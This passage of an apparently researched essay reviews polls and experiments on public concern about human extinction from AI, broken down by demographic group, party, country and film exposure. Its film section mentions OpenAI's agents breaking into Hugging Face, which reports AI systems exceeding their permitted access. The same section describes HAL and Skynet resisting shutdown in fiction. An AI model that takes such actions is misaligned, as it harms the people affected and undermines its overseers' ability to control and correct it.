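Six of the seven effects on immediate harms are positive, so if anything the warnings made people slightly more worried about AI in general. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. If it were real, it would mean that reading about extinction makes biased software seem less important by comparison. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. The published P value implies a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect there, which is consistent with a small drop but not with one as large as 0.42.

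Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that she called the existential risks "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. She also drew a modest conclusion, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems.

The experiments can't show what years of news coverage do, because people saw five headlines once and answered in the same survey. Participants also didn't have to choose between the two kinds of risk, since they could rate both a ten. Warnings about extinction might also distract governments and newsrooms without changing what ordinary people worry about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Ministers have limited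 time and staff, so these warnings could take time away from work on biased software even if the public cared about both.

These effects run in the wrong direction to explain the low ranking of extinction, which depends more on whether present worries displace distant ones. More relevant is their finding that people rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms, as one would expect, but rated the impact of the two about the same. It's odd to give an existential catastrophe roughly the same impact score as job losses or misinformation, unless people don't see extinction as uniquely bad.

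### Extinction does not strike people as uniquely bad

In a thought experiment, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between the first and second, because it accounts for most of the deaths. He thought the difference between the second and third was bigger, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time, whereas extinction would also end humanity's future.

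Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put this question to the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, with 80% of people dying in the middle outcome. They counted participants as finding extinction uniquely bad if they thought the step from 80% to 100% dying was bigger than the step from nobody to 80%. Fewer than a quarter of British and American adults did, so Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him. The researchers then gave other participants different versions of the question to find out why.

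| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans die, no further prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% | |
| With a reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% | |
| With a long future that is better than today in every way | 77% | 67% | 77% |

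*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst.*

More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when people became infertile and nobody died, though among Americans the increase in the infertility version could be chance. Sympathy for the victims therefore seems to be part of what keeps attention on the immediate deaths. In both countries, reminding people about the future roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Most people seem to overlook the value of humanity's future rather than reject it. In a later study, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a small humanity that lasts a very long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to one that ends sooner.

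This result matters a great deal to philosophers who want to justify spending money on very small risks of extinction, but it explains less about voters. Even to somebody who has never considered future generations, a disaster that killed 80% of the roughly eight billion people now alive would be far worse than high prices. The voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely therefore didn't need Parfit's argument to put that risk first.

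### How likely extinction would have to be

People might still need a high probability of extinction before they put preventing it first. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tested this in five studies between 2022 and 2024, reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They asked about extinction from any cause, and four of the five studies used American volunteers from Prolific.

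When asked about extinction by itself, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes.

The average hides a split. Extinction had an average rank of 5.3, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2.7. If people had placed it at random, spread evenly over all eight positions, the standard deviation would have been

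√((8² − 1) / 12) = 2.3.

A larger figure means answers clustered towards the two ends. Many people evidently put extinction at or near the top, and more put it near the bottom.

In the first group of Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%. The researchers also asked how high the chance would have to be for prevention to deserve the highest priority, and the median answer was 30%. For 71% of the group, this threshold was higher than their own estimate. So most people seem to think extinction is a real possibility but not likely enough to come first. In a Chinese sample of 143 people, the median estimate was 15% and the median threshold was 40%.

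However, these answers are not very consistent. In the same American group, 63% said extinction should be the highest priority and 71% set a threshold above their own estimate, so at least a third must have done both. Some probably endorsed making extinction the highest priority because people tend to agree with worthy statements in surveys.

Two experiments suggest that these thresholds have little to do with how people set priorities. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants began by saying how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. This made human extinction look larger by comparison and lowered the median threshold for it from 20% to 9.5%. But when participants weighed extinction against five other issues on a scale from −3 to +3, this half gave it hardly more weight than the other half did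 (0.64 compared with 0.54, a difference that could easily be chance).

In the second experiment, some of the 568 American participants had 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, a method that multiplies how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be. In one exercise, an unlikely volcanic eruption was worth preparing for because it could kill thousands. The researchers expected the training to make people give preventing extinction a higher priority, but it had no effect on priority. It lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, so more of them than before gave an estimate below their own threshold.

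Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. The untrained participants in the second experiment scored −0.68 on average, leaning towards the other issues, while the comparison group in the first scored 0.54, leaning towards extinction. Unless the experiments differed in their scoring or the kind of people they recruited, the way a survey leads up to the question seems to affect people's answers more than either lesson did.

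The threshold also fails to explain The Argument's poll. A voter who says AI is likely to cause human extinction presumably puts the chance above 30%, which was enough for about half of the Americans in the 2022 study. On that basis, around half of the voters who called it likely should have put AI first, but only about 7% had it in their top two. One possible reason is that Coleman and colleagues asked about this century, while the question Jain described set no deadline. A person who expects AI to end humanity in 300 years has little reason to vote on it now. If so, distance is part of the explanation after all, because it affects when people expect extinction and not only how distant it feels.

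### People feel that they can do nothing

Someone who thinks a disaster is coming but can't see a way to stop it may sensibly turn to problems they can affect. If that is common, people who call extinction likely should also doubt that anyone can prevent it, or at least that they can.

Few people think the problem is hopeless. Coleman and colleagues found that 92% of Americans thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, and 67% leaned towards yes when asked whether society could "meaningfully" reduce it this century. They had much less faith in people like themselves, rating a typical citizen's ability to reduce the risk at 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated governments at 5.8, companies at 4.9, and social movements, non-profits and influential individuals at about 3.9 or 4.0.

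So people think the power to prevent extinction lies mostly with governments and companies. This makes the low ranking more puzzling in one way, because citizens influence governments through elections. But a voter might think that Congress could reduce the risk and still expect no candidate on the ballot to try.

Complete fatalism doesn't fit the 2026 polls, in which most Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop. Asking for that makes little sense if you think it would achieve nothing. People could still doubt that the companies will listen, or think that China would carry on regardless. Research on extinction in general can't show how fatalistic people are about AI, because it is easier to imagine governments agreeing to destroy warheads than to know what would make a superintelligence safe. Coleman and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions were too broad to separate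 people who think prevention is feasible from those who think it is possible only in theory.

### People have not heard the argument

Many people who work on the risk hope the public would care more if it understood the case better. If they are right, people who hear the argument should rate the danger as more likely and then give it a higher priority. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments provide some support for the first step. A few headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

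A longer and more persuasive presentation might have a larger effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised counterarguments. Questions from the audience followed. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after.

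| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median estimate of the risk | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Average estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agreed with the Statement on AI Risk | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed with it | 73% | 85% |

People estimated the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carry on mostly unhindered. Most of the 89 people (61%) chose the same range of probabilities both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down. Two more people agreed the second time, raising agreement from 93% to 96%, and 11 more strongly agreed.

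Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Newcomers may have changed more because they had the most to learn. They may also have been more easily swayed by a confident speaker, or keener to give the answer that seemed expected that evening. The surveys were anonymous, which reduces the pressure to give an expected answer but doesn't remove it.

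The results are weak evidence about the public, because the audience chose to spend an evening on a book with that title. They were already far more worried than most people when they arrived, with a median estimate of about 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the Statement on AI Risk. People who think the idea is silly probably stayed at home, and nobody knows how the talk would have affected them. Only about half of the audience completed both surveys, and those who did may have been the ones who enjoyed the talk. There was no comparison group, and no later survey to see whether the change lasted.

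Articles and videos are easier to test on people who didn't go looking for them. But people who have just watched a video about AI and extinction will probably mention AI when asked what could cause extinction. Researchers would learn more by questioning them weeks later and having them rank AI risk against prices and healthcare, because a person can strongly agree with the Statement on AI Risk and still put the cost of living first. The Harvard survey didn't include such a ranking either.

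Lack of information could well explain why many of the 73% who didn't call extinction likely give it no thought, but it can't explain the people who did call it likely, since they had either heard the argument or reached its conclusion without it. People can also want something done without having the danger in mind. The Existential Risk Observatory found in earlier surveys that people who named AI as a possible cause of extinction often supported strict measures such as a government-mandated pause, but so did some who hadn't named it.

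### When a low ranking is reasonable

All of these explanations treat the low ranking as a puzzle, but for many people it needn't be one. Under expected value theory, the number of lives that a policy can be expected to save is

p × r × N,

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, r is the share of the risk that the policy would remove, and N is the number of people who would die. With a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction and a policy that removes a tenth of it, the result is 0.001 × 0.1 × 8 billion, or 800,000 lives. That would make a strong case for the policy. But if r is zero, the result is zero, however large p is. A voter who thinks extinction likely and also thinks that no available policy would prevent it has no reason to put it first.

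People can also doubt numbers like these. One in 1,000 gives 800,000 lives and one in a million gives 800, and hardly anyone can say which is closer to the truth, whereas voters know what their rent is. Many people also think they owe more to their family and to those who are suffering now than to a calculated number of lives. Coleman and colleagues say they didn't examine this preference closely. They use expected value only as a benchmark, and other rules for deciding under uncertainty give different answers. Some of the people who reject the Statement on AI Risk because other problems matter more may be reasoning like this, although Rethink Priorities warned in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* that the statement's wording may have prompted many of those replies.

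A low ranking is harder to defend for someone who thinks that extinction from AI is likely, that it could happen within their children's lifetime and that the government could prevent it. Nobody knows how many of The Argument's voters fit that description. A pollster could find out by asking the people who call extinction likely when they expect it, whether the government could stop it, and whether any candidate would try. If most answered "not for centuries" or "no", the low ranking would follow from their beliefs. If they expected it soon and thought it preventable, the more likely explanation would be that they have limited attention or didn't mean much by their answers.

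## Who worries more, and in which countries?

By autumn 2026, Americans on the left were clearly more likely than those on the right to fear that AI could end humanity. Other differences between groups are small or depend on the question. Women are more negative than men about AI in general but no more concerned about extinction. Young adults were far more concerned about extinction than older people in 2023, but not in spring 2026. Outside the West, most polls cover only general attitudes to AI, which tend to be more positive in countries such as China and India.

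In a survey from March 31 to April 2, 2026, YouGov asked the same people both about extinction and about AI's effects on society.

| Group | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Not concerned | Not sure | Expect negative effects on society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 45% | 40% | 16% | 40% |
| Women | 46% | 35% | 20% | 50% |
| Aged 18–29 | 43% | 35% | 22% | 44% |
| Aged 30–44 | 43% | 38% | 19% | 41% |
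| Aged 45–64 | 48% | 36% | 16% | 49% |
| Aged 65 and over | 44% | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| White | 43% | 41% | 16% | 48% |
| Black | 45% | 32% | 22% | 30% |
| Hispanic | 47% | 28% | 26% | 39% |
| No college degree | 46% | 32% | 22% | 48% |
| College degree | 43% | 48% | 10% | 40% |
| Democrats | 52% | 36% | 12% | 51% |
| Independents | 38% | 40% | 22% | 44% |
| Republicans | 48% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Chance alone could produce many of these gaps. After allowing for weighting, the margin of error on the gap is about 8 points between men and women and between graduates and non-graduates, 10 points between Democrats and Republicans, and 11 points between the youngest and oldest groups.

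### Sex, race and education

Men and women were almost equally concerned about extinction, but women were 10 percentage points more likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society. More women also said that advances in AI made them feel scared (27% of women, 19% of men) or overwhelmed (20% of women, 8% of men).

Other surveys find the same difference in general attitudes. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a European survey in which men were more positive about AI and women more negative in every country. It suggests that this may be partly because women are the main victims of deepfakes and AI-assisted harassment. Men also use AI more. In June 2025, YouGov found that 19% of American men and 7% of women had used it to help with coding, and 31% of men and 20% of women to draft or proofread text. Both explanations would account for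 why men and women might differ in general attitudes but not in fear of extinction, since extinction would kill both.

The differences by race show even more clearly that the two questions measure different things. Black Americans were much less likely than white Americans to expect bad effects on society (30% and 48%), but more of them were very concerned about extinction (25% and 14%). Among Hispanic Americans, 27% were very concerned. The survey included only 141 Black and 156 Hispanic respondents, so the exact figures are unreliable, but these gaps are slightly larger than chance would easily explain. Evidently, a person can think that AI is doing society some good and still be very concerned that it could cause extinction.

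Similar shares of graduates and non-graduates were concerned about extinction, but graduates were far more likely to say they were not concerned, because fewer of them were unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, 59% of those without a degree were concerned, compared with 47% of graduates. Leaving out the "not sure" answers makes sense if they come from people who have never thought about the subject, and education then appears to reduce worry. But if unsure people are uneasy and don't want to commit themselves, leaving them out misses some of their worry.

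Graduates were also more optimistic about AI's effect on society, with 42% expecting it to be positive compared with 25% of people without a degree. The gap was similar by income, with 44% of people in households earning at least $100,000 expecting a positive effect compared with 24% of those in households earning under $50,000. In April 2026, Fox News listed women without a college degree among the groups most negative about AI, with 60% viewing it unfavorably.

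### Age

Young adults have become much more worried about AI in general. The table, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026), shows the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
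| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The share of under-30s who were concerned rose 16 points between August 2024 and June 2026, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 19% to 11%. Over the same period, people aged 50 to 64 became less concerned. These changes largely cancelled out, which is one reason the national figure has hardly moved since 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) worded the question slightly differently in 2021, so the first row is a little less comparable than the others.

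It's less clear that young people are now more negative than older people. In the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 59% of people in their thirties and 53% of those aged 40 or over, The Pulse of NH reported. But people over 65 were still the most concerned group in Pew's survey. In YouGov's polling that spring, the youngest and oldest were equally likely to expect negative effects, and CBS News said in September that views "don't closely follow age".

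Some of this disagreement comes from how pollsters group people. ABC's figure for people aged 40 or over combines those over 65 with those in their fifties and early sixties, whom Pew found to be the least concerned. Pew also let people say they were equally concerned and excited, whereas nearly everyone in the October poll chose good or bad. Young adults used to be less worried than older people, but the polls show that they have caught up.

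The trend is very different for concern about extinction. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 or over. By spring 2026 the gap had disappeared, with 43% of the younger group and 44% of the older group concerned. This change is far too large to be explained by chance, even with a few hundred people in each group.

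Young people's high figure in 2023 probably wasn't about AI in particular. They were also more concerned about the human race ending for any reason (62% against 29%). The age gap was about as large for asteroids, climate change and an alien invasion as for AI, though there was no gap for nuclear weapons or world war. Some of the gap came from a belief that the end was near, since 30% of under-30s and 13% of over-65s thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years. Some may also have come from how young volunteers fill in online surveys, because few people of any age have a considered view on alien invasions.

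So young people don't seem to fear extinction from AI more than other people do now, although the warnings of September 2026 could have changed that. If the two pollsters' results are comparable, young adults became less concerned about extinction over the same three years in which they turned against AI in daily life. Concern about jobs is a likelier reason for that turn than fear of extinction. Pew Research Center linked young adults' growing wariness to concern that AI will take jobs, and people at the start of their careers have the most working years at stake. Young adults are also the most opposed to data centers, with 80% against a new one in their community compared with 69% of people aged 65 or over.

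### Use, knowledge and religion

People who use AI a lot, or think they know a lot about it, have been more concerned than others about it causing human extinction. YouGov found a 26-point gap between frequent users and non-users in 2023. MarketingProfs reported that in late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents.

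However, *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of surveys by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it in general. The two findings are compatible, because a person who thinks AI is extremely capable could expect both great benefits and great danger, while someone who thinks it is overrated would expect neither. But these are people's own estimates of their knowledge. Respondents who choose "a great deal" on one question may simply prefer strong answers, which would also make them more likely to choose "very concerned" on the next.

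People who have worked in the technology industry are about as concerned as everyone else, even though a larger share of them expect a technology to become more intelligent than people. In early 2026, YouGov found that 54% of people who had ever worked in the industry thought this would probably happen, compared with 46% of all adults. The industry includes people who sell phones, so we can't learn much from these figures about the people who build advanced AI.

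There is very little evidence on religion, and it comes from an October 2025 study by the website Clearer Thinking. In the study, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The problems included misinformation, job losses, autonomous weapons and people handing over more and more control to AI. Travis M. reported in *What's scaring people about AI?* that people who described themselves as more spiritual were slightly more concerned on average, but that religiosity made no significant difference. Because the score averages all 16 concerns, it can't show whether religious people fear extinction more or less than others.

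### What a regression adds

The percentages so far compare people on one trait at a time, but traits overlap. Young people use AI more than old people do, for instance. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 73% of under-30s and 52% of people aged 65 or over had used it. Suppose that age had no effect on worry, and that 63% of users and 37% of non-users were concerned about extinction, as with frequent users and non-users in 2023. The share of young people who were concerned would then be

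0.73 × 63% + 0.27 × 37% = 56%,

and the share of old people would be

0.52 × 63% + 0.48 × 37% = 51%.

A table by age would show a gap of about 5 points even though age itself made no difference. The real gap in 2023 was 30 points, so AI use alone probably didn't explain it. AI use also varies with political views. YouGov found that very liberal people were more likely than very conservative people to have tried AI but less likely to use it regularly.

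A regression deals with this by estimating the effect of all the traits at once. Clearer Thinking used a model of the form

concern = a + b₁ × (is a woman) + b₂ × spirituality + b₃ × age + … + error,

with 12 traits in total. The computer picks the values of a and the b's that make the squared errors as small as possible. Each b then estimates how much concern changes with one trait when the others stay the same. The value for being a woman was 0.25, which presumably means that women scored a quarter of a point higher on the 0-to-4 scale than men who were similar in every other respect. Spirituality was the only other trait with a noticeable effect. Age, education, income, politics and knowledge of AI had none that the study could detect.

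The model's 12 traits explained only 8% of the variation in concern, so almost all of the variation was between people with similar traits. Using the traits to predict each person's score, rather than guessing the average for everyone, would reduce the squared errors by 8% and the typical error by about 4% (√0.92 = 0.96). The 8% is probably an overestimate, because adding traits to a model always improves the fit a little by chance. Twelve irrelevant traits would be expected to explain about 3% of the variation among 403 people.

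This is good evidence against any simple stereotype of the person who worries about AI, but it doesn't prove that politics and religion are irrelevant. The model included three measures of conservatism (overall, economic and social). When several measures are nearly the same, a regression can't easily separate their effects, and all of them can look unimportant even if politics matters. Religiosity and spirituality have the same problem. The result on politics is probably right, though, because conservatism on its own was related to only two of the 16 concerns. More conservative people worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

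The study had other limits. The participants were volunteers from an online recruitment platform, and only ten called themselves experts on AI, too few to show whether experts differ from everyone else. The study also took place nine months before the incidents of summer 2026.

### Party

Travis M. concluded from the regression that concern about AI had not become politicised, but added "Yet". Polling supports both the conclusion and the caveat. In June 2025, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, but a year later Democrats were 7 points more likely to be, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026).

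| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

*Share more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.*

Republicans were originally more worried than Democrats, by 14 points. Nearly all the change since 2023 has been among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties didn't change significantly. The gap between the parties on jobs has also reversed. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. By 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats did.

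The gap between the parties closed between August 2024 and June 2025, and Donald Trump returned to the presidency in the middle of that period. The change could be explained by some people basing their view of AI on their view of him. The October 2026 poll is consistent with this explanation. According to The Pulse of NH, 92% of Democrats disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, while 80% of Republicans who identified with his MAGA movement approved and other Republicans were evenly split. But nobody has shown that people's opinion of Trump caused their opinion of AI, and Democrats may also have had more reason to notice AI's effects on issues such as inequality.

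Polls on extinction show party gaps of anything from nothing to 17 points.

| Poll | Answer counted | Left | Right | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | −3 |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | 9 |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 52% of Democrats | 48% of Republicans | 4 |
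| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| The same poll | At least a significant risk | 43% | 34% | 9 |
| The same poll | At least a moderate risk | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40% of Democrats | 24% of Republicans | 16 |

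The three rows from Politico's poll come from figures in The Blaze, a conservative news outlet, which divided people by their 2024 presidential vote. The Blaze emphasised how closely the two sides agree, and 17% of each did choose "almost certain". But 26% of people on the left chose the next answer down, "significant risk", compared with 17% on the right. Many of the people who see a significant risk but not near-certainty would also have reported a "high risk" in the October question, so a large gap on that question is compatible with the tie on "almost certain".

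The gap also depends on whether a poll compares ideologies or parties, since liberals are only part of the Democratic coalition and conservatives only part of the Republican one. If opinion changed mainly at the ends of the political spectrum, as it did on Pew's question, the gap between liberals and conservatives will be larger than the gap between the parties. In YouGov's figures, fear that AI could end humanity has risen 19 points among liberals since 2023 and fallen one point among conservatives. On Pew's question about daily life, by contrast, conservative Republicans had become markedly less concerned. Conservatives seem to have grown more comfortable with AI without becoming less afraid that it could end humanity.

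The party gap has probably also widened, from 4 and 9 points in the two spring surveys to 16 in October. This isn't certain because the questions were different, but the October poll used a probability sample, so its gap can't be due to YouGov's use of volunteers.

That leaves the statement by CBS News that views don't closely follow partisanship. It summed up a whole survey about AI, not a question about extinction, but it could be true of extinction too, because a gap that looks large in a table can still be a poor guide to what any one person thinks. If the October poll had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, 32% of them would see a high risk of extinction, and each party would be 8 points from that average. The share of the variation that party explains would be

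0.08² / (0.32 × 0.68) = 0.029,

or about 3%. Most Democrats didn't see a high risk, after all, and about a quarter of Republicans did. YouGov found a wider gap in a survey that began on the last day of CBS's interviews, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. By the same calculation, party would explain only about 6% of the variation in those answers. One journalist could fairly write that the parties are divided on AI and another that party tells you little about a person's view of it.

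How independents compare with the two parties varies by poll and question. In October, 34% of them saw a high risk of extinction, a share between those of Democrats and Republicans. In YouGov's spring survey, they were the least concerned about extinction, at 38%, and more often unsure than people in either party. But disliking AI is different from fearing that it will cause extinction, and in a Fox News poll that same month, independents were the most likely to view AI unfavorably (64%, compared with 61% of Democrats).

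The widest partisan gaps are on subjects that divided the parties before ChatGPT. In the October poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, a gap nearly twice as large as the one on extinction. YouGov found a similar gap on inequality when it asked about technology in general (70% and 44%), and a larger one on the environment (75% and 39%). The parties are closer on policy than one might expect. The Pulse of NH reported that 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In Politico's poll, 58% on the left and 44% on the right supported a pause in development, while 40% on the right wanted development to continue.

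### English-speaking and European countries

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI in general. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI?* describes a Pew survey from spring 2025 in which concern outweighed excitement in every country surveyed except Israel and South Korea. People in other English-speaking countries were nearly as worried as Americans.

Two other pollsters have found the same pattern. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compared Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States with Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. People in the English-speaking countries were consistently more likely to be negative about AI, while Western Europeans who took a side leaned slightly positive. *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds* (Booth, 2025) reported on an Ipsos poll of 23,000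 adults in 30 countries, in which people in Britain, the United States, Australia and Canada were more nervous about AI than people in the largest EU economies.

All three surveys measured general attitudes toward AI, so they don't show whether Americans fear extinction more than Germans do. Guessing from general attitudes would be risky, because within the United States the groups that most dislike AI are often not the ones most concerned about extinction.

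One explanation is that English speakers have heard more about AI. Social Europe noted that AI dominates British and American media, and reported that 41% to 45% of people in Germany, Poland, France, Hungary and Italy were neutral or didn't know whether AI was good or bad. On this view, many continental Europeans haven't made up their minds yet and could turn negative later. YouGov's survey supports this idea less, because 33% to 40% of people were neutral in each of the nine countries, including the English-speaking ones.

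Booth pointed to trust instead, since nervousness was related to how far people trusted their government to regulate AI. This is plausible, because a danger is less frightening if you think somebody competent is dealing with it. But countries differ in many other ways, and the explanation doesn't fit the United States well. Pew's international research found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the American government to regulate AI effectively, according to the South African news site IT-Online. If trust calms people, Republicans should have been clearly less concerned than Democrats, but in June 2025 the two parties were equally concerned about AI.

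### China, India and Russia

GovAI's review found that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. Consumer research shows the same contrast. In YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets*, 55% of Indians, 51% of people in the United Arab Emirates and 48% of Indonesians said they were likely to engage with AI-generated influencers, compared with 11% in Britain, Denmark and the United States. But willingness to engage with these influencers is weak evidence of whether a person thinks AI is safe.

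Online surveys may also exaggerate the difference. In countries where many people are offline, an online sample will contain too many people who are young, educated and often online, and these groups are more enthusiastic about AI, according to Pew's international research. People's habits in answering survey questions also vary between countries, and the meaning of a translated word such as "concerned" may vary too.

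People can be optimistic about AI without being confident that humanity will survive. The median estimate of extinction risk in Coleman and colleagues' small Chinese sample was three times the American one, although it covered every cause and not only AI. Even so, enthusiasm for AI in China doesn't mean that people there would dismiss the risk if a pollster asked about it directly.

Russia is an exception because pollsters there have asked about loss of control. In early November 2026, the polling firm Russian Field and the popular science site Naked Science asked 1,800 Russians online whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026), a Russian newspaper, reported that more than 60% called them justified, though the two answers it counted (18% "definitely" and 41% "rather") add up to 59%. The fears were exaggerated according to 31%.

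| Age | Fears of losing control of AI are justified |
| --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 49% |
| 30–44 | 55% |
| 45–59 | 62% |
| 60 and over | 68% |

Among Russians, belief that the fears are justified rises steadily with age. Only 24% of older Russians called the fears exaggerated, compared with 41% of the under-30s, so the rise isn't just due to older people being more willing to give an opinion. Americans showed the reverse pattern on extinction in 2023, when the young were twice as concerned as the old. But the Russian results match Pew's international research on general attitudes to AI, in which older adults tended to be more concerned and young adults more enthusiastic. The Russian poll was online, so it only reached older people who use the internet. If being online makes people more enthusiastic about AI, the true age gap could be wider.

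The Russian and American figures can't be compared directly. Russian Field asked whether a fear was reasonable, and someone can call a fear justified without feeling it, or think that people could lose control of AI without dying out. The Russian question did have an advantage over most American ones in offering respondents a ready-made way to say the fears were overblown, and nearly six in ten still called them justified.

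## Do films and fiction make people fear AI, or stop them taking the risk seriously?

Films seem to have had little effect on how most people feel about AI, and hardly anyone has tested whether they make the risk easier to dismiss. In American studies from before ChatGPT, people who watched a lot of science fiction supported AI about as much as people who watched little, and pictures of film villains alone did not change opinions. But these studies measured support for AI or for a type of weapon, so they are only indirect evidence about fear of extinction.

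Some people say that films such as *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Matrix* make the public fear AI. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quoted the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons if science fiction had not "primed us with visions of killer robots". Others say that these films make the danger sound made up, so a serious warning reminds people of a story they enjoyed and never believed.

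If films make people fear AI, people who watch more of them should be more afraid, a picture of the Terminator should make people more hostile to AI, and people should often mention films when they explain their worries. If films make the danger easy to dismiss, a reminder of the Terminator should make a warning less persuasive, and people who reject the risk should say that it sounds like fiction. Films could have both effects, on different people or even on the same person, since a film could leave someone uneasy about AI but embarrassed to admit it.

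### The film plot and the researchers' account

In the *Terminator* films, a military computer system called Skynet becomes conscious, decides that humans are its enemy and sends armed robots to kill them. The researchers say a very capable system with a goal that nobody intended could be dangerous without being conscious, hating anyone or having a body. For example, OpenAI's agents had no bodies when they broke into Hugging Face.

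Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, showed clips from *Terminator 2* to focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas. Only one participant called doomsday scenarios realistic, and that person said the real danger was nothing like the films. They thought a system "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" might destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product.

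This difference matters when someone objects that the risk is "just science fiction". If they mean that computers have no feelings and so can't want revenge, that is a good objection to Skynet but not to the researchers' argument, which doesn't depend on feelings. A danger also doesn't become less likely because a novelist thought of it first. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one.

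A stronger version of the objection is that people tend to think an event more likely if they can easily picture it, and films have made it easy to picture machines taking over. Someone who finds the idea plausible might therefore be remembering a film rather than weighing evidence, and this could be as true of AI researchers as of anyone else. The only good reply is evidence that doesn't come from films, such as tests of how AI systems behave.

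The films do overlap with the researchers' argument, though, because both include AI that resists being switched off. In *2001*, the computer HAL kills members of a spaceship's crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it, which it thinks would endanger the mission. Skynet attacks after its operators try to switch it off. A person could therefore learn some of the researchers' argument from these films, mixed up with much that has nothing to do with it.

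### Do people who watch more science fiction fear AI more?

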